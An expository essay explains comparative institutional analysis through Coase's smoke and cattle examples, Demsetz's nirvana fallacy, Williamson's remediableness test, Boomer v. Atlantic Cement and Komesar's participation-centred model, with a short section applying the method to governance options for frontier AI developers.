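# Comparative Institutional Analysis and the Choice of Governance Arrangements for Advanced AI

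## What comparative institutional analysis is

Comparative institutional analysis is a method, developed mainly by scholars of law and economics, for choosing who should make a given kind of decision. An analyst starts with a goal, such as cleaner air or safer products, and compares the processes a society could use to pursue it, including markets, lawsuits, public regulation and private standard-setting. All of these work imperfectly, so the analyst looks for the one that would serve the goal least badly under the conditions at hand. Legal scholars have applied the method to questions ranging from accident law and property to world trade. *The Importance of Being Comparative* (Cole 2000) distinguishes it from comparative law, which compares the rules of different legal systems rather than different ways of handling a problem within one system.

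The standard example is a factory whose smoke harms its neighbours. The neighbours can bargain with the owner, either paying him to burn cleaner fuel or accepting payment to put up with the soot. A neighbour can sue. A public inspector can order the owner to fit a smoke-preventing device, or a zoning rule can keep factories out of the district. The owner's trade association can adopt a code on furnaces and expel members who break it.

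The economist Ronald Coase opened *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960) with this case and discussed two further possibilities. One company could acquire both the factory and the land around it, so that a single owner weighs the smoke against the rents. Or everyone could leave the matter alone, which is sensible when every remedy would cost more than it gains. Most economists of the time recommended a measure against the factory's owner: damages, a tax equal to the harm, or removal from residential areas. Coase objected that stopping the smoke also harms the owner and the people who buy what the factory makes, and that every remedy has its own costs. He described the task as "choosing the appropriate social arrangement for dealing with the harmful effects".

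### Two meanings of "institution"

Scholars in this field do not agree on what an institution is. In *The Varieties of Comparative Institutional Analysis*, Cole collected more than a dozen definitions from law, economics, political science and sociology, some of them incompatible. Neil Komesar, the law professor most closely associated with the method, treats institutions as the large-scale processes by which a society makes decisions, such as markets, political processes and courts. The economic historian Douglass North treated them as rules. In *Institutions*, North (1991) described them as constraints that people devise to structure their dealings with one another, some formal (constitutions, statutes, property rights) and some informal (taboos, customs, codes of conduct). In his Nobel lecture, he also counted the enforcement of these constraints as part of the institution. Under his definition,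 the law of nuisance is an institution, but the court that applies it is an organisation.

Shaffer's *Comparative Institutional Analysis and a New Legal Realism* explains that each definition suits a different kind of question. North's helps explain why some societies have grown richer than others, and Komesar's helps someone decide where a particular kind of dispute should go. Governing a hazardous activity is a problem of the second kind, so "institution" has Komesar's meaning from here on, and what North calls institutions are called "rules". This choice loses little, because rules still have a place in the analysis. Cole suggests treating each of Komesar's processes as an arena in which rules of North's kind shape what people do. A court may then perform quite differently after its rules of evidence change and still be the same institution.

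In comparative institutional analysis, a governance arrangement is an assignment of decisions to one or more institutions. For example, a town might leave smoke damage to the courts and furnace design to an inspector.

### Markets, courts, regulators and voluntary bodies

Komesar, in *Imperfect Alternatives* (1994), sorted institutions into the market, the political process and the courts, and admitted that other groupings would serve other purposes. Shaffer points out that this grouping gives less prominence to administrative agencies, which do much of the governing in modern states, and to the many forms of private governance. Both matter for new technology, which is a reason to work with four kinds of institution.

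A market produces its results through many separate purchases, contracts and refusals to deal. When a factory pollutes a town, for example, nobody decides how much smoke the town will have. House-hunters avoid the streets downwind, rents there fall, and a landlord may find it worth paying the factory to fit a filter. The outcome depends on what buyers and sellers know, and on whether the people who suffer the smoke can strike a bargain.

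A court decides disputes that people bring to it, based on the facts of each case. It can award damages or issue an injunction, an order to stop. Coase recounts a 1913 English case about a fried-fish shop that had opened near some better houses. The shopkeeper argued that an injunction would hurt the poor people who ate there. The judge granted it anyway because the shopkeeper could trade elsewhere in the neighbourhood, and the order did not cover the whole street. No general rule could have fitted the circumstances so closely. But the court acted only because a neighbour sued, and courts have limited resources for hearing such claims.

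A regulator is a public body that applies rules, permits or inspections under powers a legislature has given it. It can act without waiting for a complaint, and it can call on the police to enforce its orders. Coase thought this could make regulation cheaper than private dealing, especially where smoke affects many people. But he also warned that officials make mistakes, face political pressure and have no competitor to keep them efficient, and that a general rule will apply to some cases it does not fit.

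A voluntary body is a private organisation that sets or checks standards for members or clients who choose to join or hire it. Examples are the trade association with its furnace code and a laboratory that certifies filters for a fee. Members or their committees write the standard, and the usual penalty is expulsion or loss of the certificate. The obvious weakness is that a firm that dislikes the standard can generally leave, though the political scientist Elinor Ostrom documented conditions under which communities govern shared resources by their own rules.

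### The economic ideas behind the comparison

An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on someone outside the transaction that produced it. For example, a factory and its customers may agree on a price that covers coal and wages but not the damage smoke does to the neighbours' laundry. The factory then makes more smoke than it would if it had to pay for that damage. *Understanding Global Governance* (Komesar, Maduro and colleagues, 2014) describes externalities as failures of participation, because the neighbours are affected by the deal but have no part in it.

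In principle they could buy their way in. Coase illustrated this with cattle that stray onto a farmer's land. Two steers destroy three tons of crops a year, three steers destroy six, and a ton sells for $1, so the third steer does $3 of damage. If the law makes the cattle-raiser liable, he pays $3 for keeping that steer. If it doesn't, the farmer will offer him up to $3 to get rid of it, which he gives up by keeping it. Either way the third steer costs him $3, so he keeps it only if the extra meat is worth more. The legal rule affects who ends up richer but not the size of the herd.

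This holds only if bargaining is free, an assumption that Coase called very unrealistic. Transaction costs are the costs of finding the other party to a deal, negotiating, drawing up the contract, and checking that people stick to it. Suppose the third steer brings its owner $2 a year after his other expenses, and a deal with the farmer would cost $5 to arrange. Removing the steer would save $3 of crops and lose the owner $2, and nobody will spend $5 for a net gain of $1. The owner therefore keeps the steer if he isn't liable for the crop damage, but gives it up without any bargaining if he is. So when deals are costly, the choice of legal rule affects what people produce as well as who pays.

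Smoke is harder to deal with because it affects many people. Suppose it costs each of 500 households $40 a year, and a filter would cost $8,000 a year. Every household would be better off if each paid $16 for the filter. But a household that doesn't pay gets the same clean air as long as the others do, and every household can reason this way. Economists call this free-riding. It is part of the wider problem of collective action, the difficulty of getting many people to act for a shared benefit, which the economist Mancur Olson examined in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). The problem arises in politics and litigation as well as in markets, since the organisers of a petition or lawsuit spend more time and money on it than the other people who benefit.

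The last distinction, between regulation and liability, is when the public authority steps in. Regulation consists of rules, permits or inspections that a public body applies before harm occurs. It would forbid the owner to light a furnace without a filter. Liability is a duty to pay for harm, which courts enforce after the harm has occurred. It would make the owner pay for a neighbour's ruined roof. An owner who expects to pay damages also has a reason to fit the filter beforehand.

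### The method in steps

In practice the method comes down to six steps.

1. **Fix the goal.** Komesar (1981), in *In Search of a General Approach to Legal Analysis*, deliberately left the choice of goal outside the analysis. In the smoke case the goal might be to keep the combined cost of smoke damage and smoke prevention as low as possible.
2. **List the feasible arrangements.** The list includes combinations, and it includes doing nothing. An inspectorate that the town has no money to staff does not belong on it.
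3. **Describe the conditions.** How many people breathe the smoke, and how much does each of them lose? Can they tell which chimney it came from? Could the owner pay a large judgment? How many cases can the courts take?
4. **Predict how each arrangement would perform under those conditions.** The prediction covers the faults of every candidate, in equal detail.
5. **Compare the predictions** by the same criterion.
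6. **Revise.** Conditions change, and the choice itself can change them. Shaffer reports a criticism of Komesar's framework as too static: once a society hands a question to one institution, the others react, and people who had no voice when the law was made may resist it when officials try to apply it.

The third step matters a great deal because the same goal can call for different arrangements in different circumstances. In another of Coase's cases, a doctor's consulting room stands beside a confectioner's noisy machines. The two neighbors can talk, and a clear legal starting point may be all they need. If a whole city lies downwind of the factory, bargaining is hopeless, a lawsuit may cost any single household more than it recovers, and the inspector looks better.

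Choosing a goal does not settle which institution should pursue it. Komesar and colleagues remark that choosing the goal would be enough if a society could tell an oracle what it wanted and have it done, but real decisions emerge from the people who take part in them. They therefore question the usual pairings of efficiency with markets, individual liberty with courts, and fairer incomes with politics.

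The steps set out what an analyst should look for, but the analyst still has to do the research. Shaffer calls Komesar's version a framework rather than a theoretical model, and argues that it is empty without empirical study of how actual courts, agencies and markets behave. A careless prediction at the fourth step will make the answer at the fifth worthless, even if the analyst is confident in it.

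### Choosing a criterion

Ranking arrangements requires a criterion, and the method does not provide one. Cole lists five candidates. An analyst may judge by personal or ideological conviction, or by net social welfare, which is the sum of everyone's gains and losses, including transaction costs. The philosopher John Rawls's maximin principle favours the arrangement under which the worst-off do best, and the economist Amartya Sen's capability approach looks at what people are actually able to do and be. The fifth candidate is the political scientist Harold Lasswell's set of eight values, among them wealth, respect, enlightenment and power, which an arrangement should advance on balance.

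The choice of criterion can reverse the result. Suppose the factory earns more than its smoke destroys, and the people downwind are the poorest in town. The factory should run under net welfare, whether or not anyone compensates them. It should probably stop or clean up under maximin, unless those same people work there and would lose their wages.

Cole rejects conviction as a criterion because it settles the answer before the comparison starts. He prefers criteria that offer some workable measure of consequences, and otherwise asks only that scholars state which criterion they are using. Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell, whom he cites, are stricter. In *Fairness versus Welfare* (2002), they argue that anyone who gives fairness weight independently of welfare is committed to policies that would leave everybody worse off.

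Scholars of the method also disagree about whether welfare should be the measure. Shaffer places Cole and the trade lawyer Joel Trachtman in a camp that compares institutions by efficiency. Komesar, Miguel Maduro and Shaffer himself study who manages to take part in each institution, and leave the goal open. Shaffer thinks it presumptuous to prescribe a single goal for all policy when people want such different things. His objection has merit, but analysts still need a criterion to judge outcomes. Knowing that landlords carry more weight than tenants at the zoning board helps to predict what the board will do, but whether its decision is bad depends on what the board was for, unless equal participation is itself the aim. The study of participation belongs mainly to the prediction step, where welfare analysts need it just as much. Shaffer accepts that the two approaches are related and need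 not conflict.

Komesar also suggested that much of what lawyers present as a dispute over goals is really an unspoken judgement about which institutions work. For example, someone who insists that liberty requires strong courts may want the same liberties as her opponent but have less faith in legislatures.

### Where the method came from

Lawyers were comparing institutions before economists gave them a measure for doing so. *The Making of "The Legal Process"* (Eskridge and Frickey, 1994) traces the practice to the idea of "institutional competence", which Felix Frankfurter, a Harvard professor and later a Supreme Court justice, developed in the 1930s. He held that each part of government is good at particular things, and that governing well means giving each decision to the part suited to it. Henry Hart of Harvard and two colleagues, one of them Walter Gellhorn, used the idea in teaching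 materials for 1941–42. The materials examined how private practice, judges, legislatures and agencies had in turn answered one question, a carrier's liability for damage to goods in storage after a journey. Gellhorn concluded that courts were badly equipped to gather the social and economic facts on which policy depends, whereas a legislature could investigate or delegate the matter to an agency. Hart and Albert Sacks later produced *The Legal Process*, whose 1958 "tentative edition" gave the legal process school its name but was not published until the 1990s.

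Cole argues that Coase's concept of transaction costs first allowed scholars to compare institutional arrangements on a consistent scale. Earlier institutional economists had collected many facts, which Coase dismissed as "waiting for a theory, or a fire." In *Costly Institutions as Substitutes*, Pagano and Vatiero credit Coase with showing that every institution has costs, including the market. They also criticize him for treating institutions only as substitutes, when some work better together, and for overlooking the cost of moving from one to another.

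Komesar applied the economics to the lawyers' question. In 1981 he complained that economic analysts of law examined the strengths and failings of only one institution, the market. At that stage he wanted to explain what judges do by treating them as though they were searching for the least imperfect institution. His later books also advised on which institution to choose. Ostrom, working in political science, defined institutions as working rules, much as North did, and mostly sought to explain why some groups solve their shared problems and others fail. The economist Masahiko Aoki, who used the phrase "comparative institutional analysis" in the title of a 2001 book, saw institutions as shared beliefs about how others will behave, which last because acting on them keeps confirming them. He also studied how institutions support one another. Cole concludes that the name covers a family of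 approaches. Komesar's is the one designed for choosing between institutions, and it can draw on the others where they explain more, as Ostrom's does about self-governing groups.

### The case of advanced AI

A small number of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train the most capable AI models. These companies are usually called frontier developers. Some of the people a model might harm are the developer's customers, such as a firm that relies on faulty code. They have a contract and can take their business elsewhere. Others have no dealings with the developer. They include victims of fraud or cyberattacks carried out with the model's help and, in the disasters that worry many researchers, very large numbers of people in countries where the developer has no office. The harm to them is an externality, like the smoke.

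Proposals for governing advanced AI draw on all four kinds of institution. Some would rely on contracts, insurance and developers' concern for their reputations. Others would make developers liable in court for the damage their models do, or have a public agency test and license models before release. Voluntary bodies could write safety standards and audit the companies that sign up to them. Some proposals combine institutions. In a regulatory market, for example, the government sets the required outcomes and developers must buy oversight from competing, government-licensed private regulators.

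## Comparing real alternatives instead of ideals

People who want to move a decision from one institution to another usually begin with a complaint about the institution that has it now. The factory's neighbours cannot strike a bargain with the owner, so the town needs an inspector. The inspector is lazy, so the neighbours should go to court. Either recommendation may be right, but neither follows from the complaint. The argument for comparing institutions runs like this:

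1. Every institution available for a given problem handles it imperfectly.
2. A fault in one of them therefore does not show that another would do better, because the other has faults too, and they may be worse.
3. A change is worth making only if it leaves people better off after they have paid for it.
4. So anyone who proposes a change has to estimate the faults of the replacement as well as those of the existing arrangement.

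An example shows why the estimate matters. In the town of 500 households, smoke does $20,000 of damage a year, and a filter would cost $8,000 a year. The filter would save the town $12,000 a year, before counting the cost of making the owner fit it and keep it running. If an inspectorate can do that for $7,000 a year, the filter and enforcement together cost $15,000, and the town gains. If the inspectorate costs $13,000, the total is $21,000, and the town does better to put up with the smoke.

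Someone who considers only the $12,000 commits the nirvana fallacy by judging an existing arrangement against an ideal instead of a feasible alternative. Komesar's broader term, "single-institution analysis", covers any recommendation to change institutions made after examining the faults of only one candidate. An analyst can make this mistake without imagining an ideal, by never asking what the inspectorate would cost.

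A fault in one institution is some evidence that another would be better, but it isn't conclusive. If an inspector takes bribes, that is some reason to replace him, since the average replacement would probably be more honest. But whoever bribed him may bribe the replacement too, and institutions tend to get worse together as a problem gets harder.

### Coase, Demsetz and Williamson

Coase developed the argument against Arthur Pigou, the Cambridge economist whose *The Economics of Welfare* (1920) treated harm to outsiders as a reason for government to intervene. Coase replied in 1960 that preventing the harm has costs too. In 1964 he applied the same thinking to institutions, in remarks that Cole treats as the starting point of Komesar's method. He complained that economists had been contemplating optimal systems when the real choice lay between "social arrangements which are all more or less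 failures". Schlag (2023) argues that lawyers have largely missed this side of Coase because they concentrate on the "Coase theorem", the result about costless bargaining.

Coase (1988), in *The Firm, the Market, and the Law*, used Pigou as an example of a careful writer who failed to follow his own advice. Pigou had warned against comparing private enterprise with the best adjustment "that economists in their studies can imagine", since officials may be ignorant, corrupt or under pressure from interest groups. Later in the same chapter, he decided that expert commissions, whose members served long terms and did not face voters, had overcome these defects. One of his examples was the US Interstate Commerce Commission, which regulated railways. Congress had set it up in 1887, yet Pigou still called it "recently developed" in 1952 and apparently never checked how it had performed. Coase called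 this approach "blackboard economics". The teacher at the blackboard has all the information and sets every tax and price, and nobody in a real government holds that position.

Coase argued that even a perfectly honest and competent government would leave much smoke pollution alone, because finding out the costs to polluters and to the people harmed, and then running a scheme to address the smoke, would often cost more than the scheme gained.

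In a 1962 paper, Kenneth Arrow argued that private firms invest too little in invention and concluded that the best allocation would require government, or some other body not run for profit, to finance research. The economist Harold Demsetz's *Information and Efficiency* (1969), a critique of that paper, called this a "nirvana approach" and listed three fallacies to which it is prone. The Fraser Institute's *The Nirvana Approach* (2023), a sympathetic account from a free-market think tank, reproduces the main passages.

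One is the belief that the grass is always greener on the other side. Arrow recommended government finance without closely examining how government would choose projects. He discussed some difficulties near the end of his paper but did not reconsider his verdict on the market because of them.

Another mistake Demsetz identified is the free lunch fallacy. Arrow had called the economy non-optimal because it lacks certain contracts for shifting risk, under which a seller delivers goods only if a stated event occurs. Demsetz replied that if such a market would cost more to run than people would gain from it, its absence wastes nothing. He said the same about insurance. Insured people take less care, so insurers leave some risks uncovered, but this is no more inefficient than mining companies leaving iron ore in the ground when it costs too much to dig up.

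Anyone who answers that the problem would disappear if insured people were more careful commits the remaining fallacy, "the people could be different". Demsetz added that officials dislike risk too. In his example, politicians hold back improvements to the postal service because layoffs might cost them votes.

The iron-ore reply works only if somebody has measured the costs, and Demsetz just assumed that the missing contracts would cost more than they were worth. If the absence of a market proves that it wouldn't be worth its cost, every missing market is efficient by definition and no comparison takes place. The Fraser Institute chapter cites the Chicago Board Options Exchange, which opened in 1973, to support Demsetz's claim that contracts of this sort did exist. But the exchange opened only four years after his article, which may also mean that in 1969 the trade was already worth having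 and nobody had yet organised it.

The economist Oliver Williamson, known for explaining why firms make some things themselves and buy others, turned the argument into a test he called remediableness. An arrangement counts as inefficient only if someone can describe a feasible alternative and put it in place with expected net gains. If nobody can, Williamson presumes it is efficient, though evidence may rebut this.

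The smoky town shows how the three writers differ. Demsetz gives grounds for rejecting the claim that the $12,000 is waste, since no one can have the filter without paying for enforcement. Coase asks the factual question of which arrangement yields the most after running costs, and on the lower cost estimate the answer is the inspectorate, by $5,000 a year. Williamson also counts the cost of getting there. At an interest rate of 5 per cent, saving $5,000 a year for ever is worth $100,000 today. If passing the law, setting up the office and overcoming the owner's opposition would cost $120,000, the smoke is not remediable and the town should leave it. Coase did write at the end of his 1960 essay that the cost of moving to a new system counts, but he made little of the point, while Williamson made it part of the definition of inefficiency.

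### Boomer v. Atlantic Cement

In *Imperfect Alternatives*, Komesar analyzes a lawsuit against Atlantic Cement, which began production at a plant near Albany, New York, in 1962. The company had more than $45 million invested there and employed over 300 people. Dirt, smoke and vibration from the plant damaged the land around it, and the landowners sued. The trial court found a nuisance and awarded damages for the harm so far, but refused to order the plant to stop. It also put the permanent damage to the seven plaintiffs at $185,000 in case both sides wished to settle for that sum, which they did not.

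New York's established rule favoured the landowners. In an earlier case, the state's highest court had upheld an injunction against a pulp mill worth more than a million dollars because it polluted a farmer's stream. The court had refused to weigh the farmer's loss of $100 a year against the mill's much larger one. In *Boomer v Atlantic Cement Co*, Judge Bergan (1970), writing for a majority of four to one, departed from the rule because it would have closed the cement plant at once. The court ordered an injunction that would lapse when the company paid permanent damages. After that, neither the plaintiffs nor later owners of their land could sue again.

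Lawyers usually discuss the decision in terms that Guido Calabresi and Douglas Melamed introduced in 1972. Under a property rule, anyone who wants to override a right must buy it at a price the holder accepts. An injunction gives the landowners this protection. A liability rule lets the polluter override the right by paying a price that a court sets. Komesar treats the choice between these rules as a choice of institution. An injunction leaves the market to decide whether the dust continues, whereas a court that awards damages makes that decision itself.

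An injunction need not close the plant, because the company could pay the landowners not to enforce it. The landowners lose $185,000 from the dust and the company would lose far more by shutting down, so any payment between those amounts would leave both sides better off, and no judge would have to work out what clean air is worth to each household. But any of the seven plaintiffs could refuse to sign, and all of them would know how much the company had at stake. A landowner who had lost $25,000 might hold out for $1 million. If several did so, the talks could fail and the plant would stand idle, although everyone would have preferred that it keep running and the company pay.

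Damages take away the plaintiffs' power to hold out, but the court has to set the right amount. To do that, it needs to know the present and future cost of the dust, including losses that do not show up in land values. If the true loss is $500,000, the company still pays only $185,000, and bargaining will not correct the mistake because the plaintiffs have nothing left to sell.

A single payment also weakens the company's incentive to reduce the damage, because once it has paid, a better filter no longer reduces what it owes these neighbours. Judge Jasen said in dissent that the majority was "licensing a continuing wrong". The majority expected the risk of such payments to spur research, which is plausible for a firm planning a new plant but much less so for one that has already paid. The trial court's arrangement, which let the landowners sue again after each new loss, would have preserved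 the incentive but led to repeated lawsuits.

Jasen and the majority each examined the other's remedy more closely than their own. Jasen wanted an injunction that would take effect in 18 months unless the company had stopped the dust by then. The majority doubted that anyone would invent better equipment so quickly, since progress depended on research across the whole cement industry, and it expected repeated requests for extensions. Jasen conceded that the plant already had the most modern dust controls and replied only that better ones might still be possible.

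Textbooks advise injunctions when few people have to bargain and damages when many do. Krier and Schwab questioned this reasoning in *Property Rules and Liability Rules*, because large numbers of victims with different losses make it hard for a judge to estimate those losses as well as hard for the parties to bargain. Choosing damages just because bargaining is hard is a small example of single-institution analysis, since it considers the limits of bargaining but not those of courts.

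The judges also compared courts with government. Bergan wrote that courts were not equipped to make policy on air pollution, and admitted that effective control was far off "even with the full public and financial powers of government". He then left the health of everyone else in the valley to public agencies, without asking how likely they were to act. Rendleman (2024), in *Rejecting Property Rules-Liability Rules for Boomer's Nuisance Remedy*, objects that a preference for damages undervalues public health and the environment. The law professor Douglas Kysar disputes the low opinion of courts, arguing in a passage quoted in a blog post, *Tort and environmental regulation* (2017), that regulation may have owed its sophistication to earlier lawsuits. If he is right, a court that steps aside may leave the regulator worse informed.

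### From markets to government and back again

Arrow and Pigou both moved from a fault in the market to confidence in government. The opposite mistake, moving from a fault in government to confidence in the market, is just as common. Public choice theory applies economic reasoning to politics and assumes that voters, officials and lobbyists pursue their own interests. A critique in The American Prospect (1991) argued that its followers show that interest groups distort regulation and then assume that private markets do better "routinely and automatically". According to the magazine, the theory played an important role in the economic policy of Presidents Reagan and Bush.

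Demsetz's defenders can make the same mistake. The Fraser Institute chapter calls the absence of Arrow's contracts a market success, arguing that markets eliminate whatever costs more than it is worth. Yet it treats the existence of American rice subsidies as evidence that government is inefficient. A supporter of the subsidies could apply the chapter's reasoning about markets and argue that they survive because removing them would cost more than it is worth. Supporting either inference would require measuring the costs and benefits.

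Distrust of legislatures can also lead to excessive faith in courts. The legal scholar Richard Epstein wants judges to order compensation for a wide range of government rules that reduce the value of land. Komesar replies, in Cole's account, that courts could resolve only a small fraction of the claims this would generate, and that a judiciary big enough for the rest would be a different kind of institution. Komesar also thinks that small, well-organised interests are behind most such rules. Taxpayers in general would pay the compensation, not those interests, which could keep lobbying at other people's expense. He concludes that even landowners might be better off relying on the legislature, despite its faults.

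Cole believes that one-sided advice keeps reform in a cycle in which market failures lead to government remedies, the remedies fail, and people call for markets again. American railways have been through such a cycle. Congress created the Interstate Commerce Commission after complaints about railway companies' rates, freed most freight rates in 1980 after complaints about regulation, and abolished the Commission at the end of 1995.

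A reversal does not prove that anyone made a mistake. Lorries competed with trains in 1980 but not in 1887, so regulation may have suited the earlier period and not the later one. The circle Cole describes arises when reformers compare the known faults of an existing institution with the promised merits of its replacement, which has no record of complaints because it has not yet operated. He recommends comparing the expected costs of the proposal with the observed costs of the failure it is supposed to cure. We cannot tell from a few well-known histories how often reforms go in circles.

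### Objections and replies

In *Toward a Theory of Property Rights* (1967), Demsetz broke the rule he laid down two years later, that real alternatives should be compared with each other. He wanted to explain why private property in land tends to replace common property, using the history of fur hunting in a Canadian indigenous community. He argued that hunters who share land would find it very costly to agree on limits. He assumed that any change needed everyone's consent, so each hunter could hold out. Private ownership therefore looked better. Cole points out that Demsetz never estimated the cost of converting the common land into private holdings, which would also have required agreement or force. The proper comparison was between full privatisation and common ownership under improved rules. Cole grants that Demsetz's conclusion may still be correct, even though his support for it is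 flawed. The mistake doesn't weaken the argument for comparing real alternatives, but it suggests that endorsing the argument gives little protection against the error.

A more serious objection is that remediableness favours whatever already exists. Suppose $50,000 of the $120,000 that ruled out the town's inspectorate would go on defeating the factory owner's lawyers and lobbyists. Without that expense, the change would cost $70,000 and bring a gain worth $100,000. The owner has made his smoke "efficient" by threatening to fight for it. Williamson can reply that the $50,000 is a real cost, and a council deciding whether to act should count it. But although that cost gives the council a reason not to act, it is a poor reason to call the smoke efficient. An analyst can report the result both with and without the cost of the owner's resistance. The second figure, a net gain of $30,000, is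 useful to anyone with the power to curb that resistance.

Comparing institutions does not in itself favour the existing arrangement, because leaving things alone is one of the options and its faults count fully. Someone who defends a smoky factory by listing the failings of inspectors has also examined only one institution. Coase opposed intervention more strongly than his argument justified. He called the case for it a factual question, but then declared a presumption against it, partly because harmful side effects are everywhere and partly because American studies had found that regulation commonly made matters worse. The studies are evidence about the fields they covered. The prevalence of side effects suggests that no government could sensibly tackle them all, but it does not show which ones to leave alone.

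The people who know most about an alternative often have a reason to call it infeasible. In the cement case, the central question was whether better dust controls could be available within 18 months, and the company had every reason to say no. Political feasibility is even harder to judge. Pigou defended his confidence in officials by claiming that honesty in English public life had improved. This was a legitimate kind of claim, since people do behave differently under different rules, but he did not check it. It helps to name the obstacle that rules out an option and who controls it. A shortage of engineers limits everyone for a time. A legislature's unwillingness to pay for inspectors limits the inspectorate, but the legislature cannot cite its own unwillingness as a reason why nothing can be done.

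A related difficulty is that new institutions have no performance to observe. Analysts cannot require a record without rejecting every new institution, or rely on promises without accepting them all. They can partly solve this by breaking a proposal into tasks that existing bodies already perform. A town planning its first furnace inspectorate, for example, can look at how well other inspectorates have measured smoke, kept their staff honest and won cases in court. It can also try the scheme in one district for two years, though trials reveal little about rare disasters, and factories may behave better than usual while they are being watched. If neither method yields a usable estimate, the town needs a rule for choosing under ignorance.

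It would be a mistake to conclude that ideals are useless. In 1964 Coase allowed that thinking about an optimal system may suggest improvements, even though he judged its general influence "pernicious". Arithmetic supports the concession. Let V* be the value of the ideal, and let V₁ and V₂ be the values of two real arrangements. Each falls short of the ideal by some amount, and the difference between the shortfalls is

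(V* − V₁) − (V* − V₂) = V₂ − V₁.

An analyst who measures how far each of two arrangements falls short of an ideal will rank them the same way as one who compares them directly, because the ideal cancels out. The nirvana fallacy comes from measuring only one shortfall. In the town, leaving the smoke alone costs $12,000 a year more than the ideal, a filter that needs no enforcement. The cheaper inspectorate costs $7,000 a year more than the ideal, so it is better than leaving the smoke alone by $5,000 a year. Unlike the direct comparison, measuring against the ideal also shows that no alternative to the inspectorate could save the town more than another $7,000 a year, which limits what the town should spend on looking for one.

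## Who takes part in markets, courts and politics

To compare two arrangements, an analyst has to predict what each would do. Komesar starts with the people a decision affects and asks which of them will take part in it. Taking part includes buying or refusing to buy, voting, lobbying, commenting on a draft rule and suing. Komesar and colleagues hold that markets, political processes and courts all respond to whoever takes part, and all leave some people out. Whether people take part depends on how much they would gain and how much money and effort it would take.

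In *The Administrative Process from the Bottom Up* (2017), Komesar and Wagner assume that officials mostly react to the people who reach them, though they admit this is a simplification. They treat officials' motives as secondary, whereas most scholars of administrative law begin by asking how competent or honest judges and officials are. Their assumption helps them explain how well-meaning officials can produce lopsided results, and how selfish people can sometimes produce fair ones.

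### Stakes and participation costs

The benefit of taking part depends on a person's stake, which is what they could gain or lose from the decision. The distribution of stakes matters as well as their size, since a $20 million loss may fall on one company or on a million residents. Participation costs are the time, effort and money an affected person needs to learn about an issue, organise with others and act. Learning is usually the largest part. It means noticing that there is an issue, working out how it affects them, and finding out who will decide it and when.

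Suppose a power station drops soot on a city of a million people, and cleaning it up costs each resident $20 a year. A filter would stop the soot and cost the power company $10 million a year. Residents would save $20 million a year, for a net gain of $10 million before the cost of enforcement. But the soot could come from several chimneys, and a resident would need $50 worth of time to find out which one is responsible and whether a filter would work.

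She has reason to act if

p × s > c,

where s is her stake, c is what taking part costs her, and p is how much her taking part raises the chance of the result she wants. With s = $20 and c = $50, p would have to exceed 2.5, and no probability can exceed 1. She would stay out even if her word alone could decide the matter. The company has $10 million at stake, so a campaign costing $500,000 pays if it improves the company's chances by more than five percentage points. The residents together have twice as much at stake as the company, but only the company acts.

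Komesar and Wagner stress that the silent majority is neither stupid nor naturally passive. Almost everyone belongs to one on most issues. Its members often never learn that a policy harms them, and sometimes they believe that it helps them. The classic example is the American law at issue in *Carolene Products*, a 1938 Supreme Court case, which kept a cheaper milk product off the market, supposedly to protect consumers' health.

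### Two biases and two forces

Komesar calls the company's advantage minoritarian bias, the excess influence of a few parties who each have a lot at stake over many who each have little. Being few also helps because ten companies can agree on a campaign more easily than a million residents can, and once they have hired a lobbyist, the next campaign costs less. Influence is "excess" only relative to a goal, which here is roughly efficiency, by which $20 million of damage should outweigh a $10 million filter.

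Many theories of interest groups in economics and political science stop at this point. Komesar observed that the same variables also predict when the few will lose. Suppose a reporter traces the soot to the power station and the story leads the evening news. Residents now learn about it with almost no effort, and those who were going to vote anyway can vote against a mayor who protects the company, which cannot match a million votes. Press coverage of disasters has influenced real legislation in this way. Congress passed the Superfund law on toxic waste after the discovery of buried chemicals at Love Canal, and the Oil Pollution Act after the Exxon Valdez spill.

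The larger group also benefits when some members have more at stake than others, as is usually the case. A laundry chain in the city that might lose $400,000 a year to soot has reason to pay for a study, tell residents the results and threaten the mayor with their votes. Komesar calls such members a catalytic subgroup. They are unreliable representatives, because the chain might drop its campaign in return for a private payment and few residents would find out. Non-profit groups can play the same role, but they may follow the priorities of the foundations that fund them.

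The rules of politics also matter. Voters in a small jurisdiction are easier to organise, and a small legislature makes it easier to see who voted for what.

A majority can also have too much influence and ignore heavy costs to a small group, which is called majoritarian bias. Suppose a town of 10,000 voters decides to put its rubbish tip beside 50 houses. Each voter can easily see that this saves them $30 a year, which comes to $300,000 in total. Each of the 50 households loses $20,000 a year, or $1 million in total. They will go to the public meeting to object, but they will still lose the vote. Komesar and Wagner cite much graver cases, including racial segregation laws in the United States and the internment of Japanese-Americans during the Second World War. Shaffer adds the security policies introduced after the attacks of September 11, 2001. The majority had good reason to be afraid,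 but the policies affected minorities most severely.

The two-force model combines these tendencies. The few dominate when the majority is inactive, but may suffer badly when it is fully active and the issue is simple. Between these extremes, the two groups can offset each other and produce a reasonable law, even if everyone involved is selfish. Such a law may still achieve little if the few can weaken it later, when an agency fills in the details.

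### Markets

Minoritarian bias appears in markets when sellers know more than buyers and each purchase is too small to make it worth learning what the sellers know. In the soot case, the residents could pay for the company's filter at $10 each. But none of them will spend $50 to find this out, let alone collect the money, so the company alone decides how much soot the city gets. A window filter for her own flat would cost a resident $60 a year, more than the soot costs her.

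A market can sometimes correct a harm that no one would report to an official. When companies secretly agree to keep a price high, each customer overpays a little and has no reason to complain to an agency. A competitor outside the agreement doesn't complain either, because it can make money by undercutting the price. Komesar and Wagner use this case to show that someone may stay out of one institution because another serves them better.

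Majorities can do harm through markets too. Shaffer gives the examples of people of colour looking for housing and places that bear the hazards of making goods for everyone else.

### Legislatures and agencies

A legislature debating a filter law would hear from the power company and hardly any residents, but its members would have to consider what might happen if the press covered the debate. Agency officials have less to fear, because detailed rules get less press attention than new laws and are harder to understand. Komesar and Wagner therefore expect minoritarian bias to be worse in agencies than in legislatures.

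US law gives everyone a formal right to take part in rulemaking. Agencies must publish most draft rules, invite comments and consider what they receive. In practice, an agency can ignore a letter that only expresses anger about soot, but it has to address specific evidence about the draft, which takes expertise to produce. The draft of the Volker rule, which restricts banks' trading on their own account, ran to more than 125 pages and drew over 8,000 comments. Most were form letters, but about 150 were long and detailed, the longest at 19,500 words. For one workplace-safety standard, the agency spent four years on a record that included 105,000 pages of testimony. Presidents have told agencies to write in plain English and add summaries, but one study found that the summaries tended to be harder to read than the rules.

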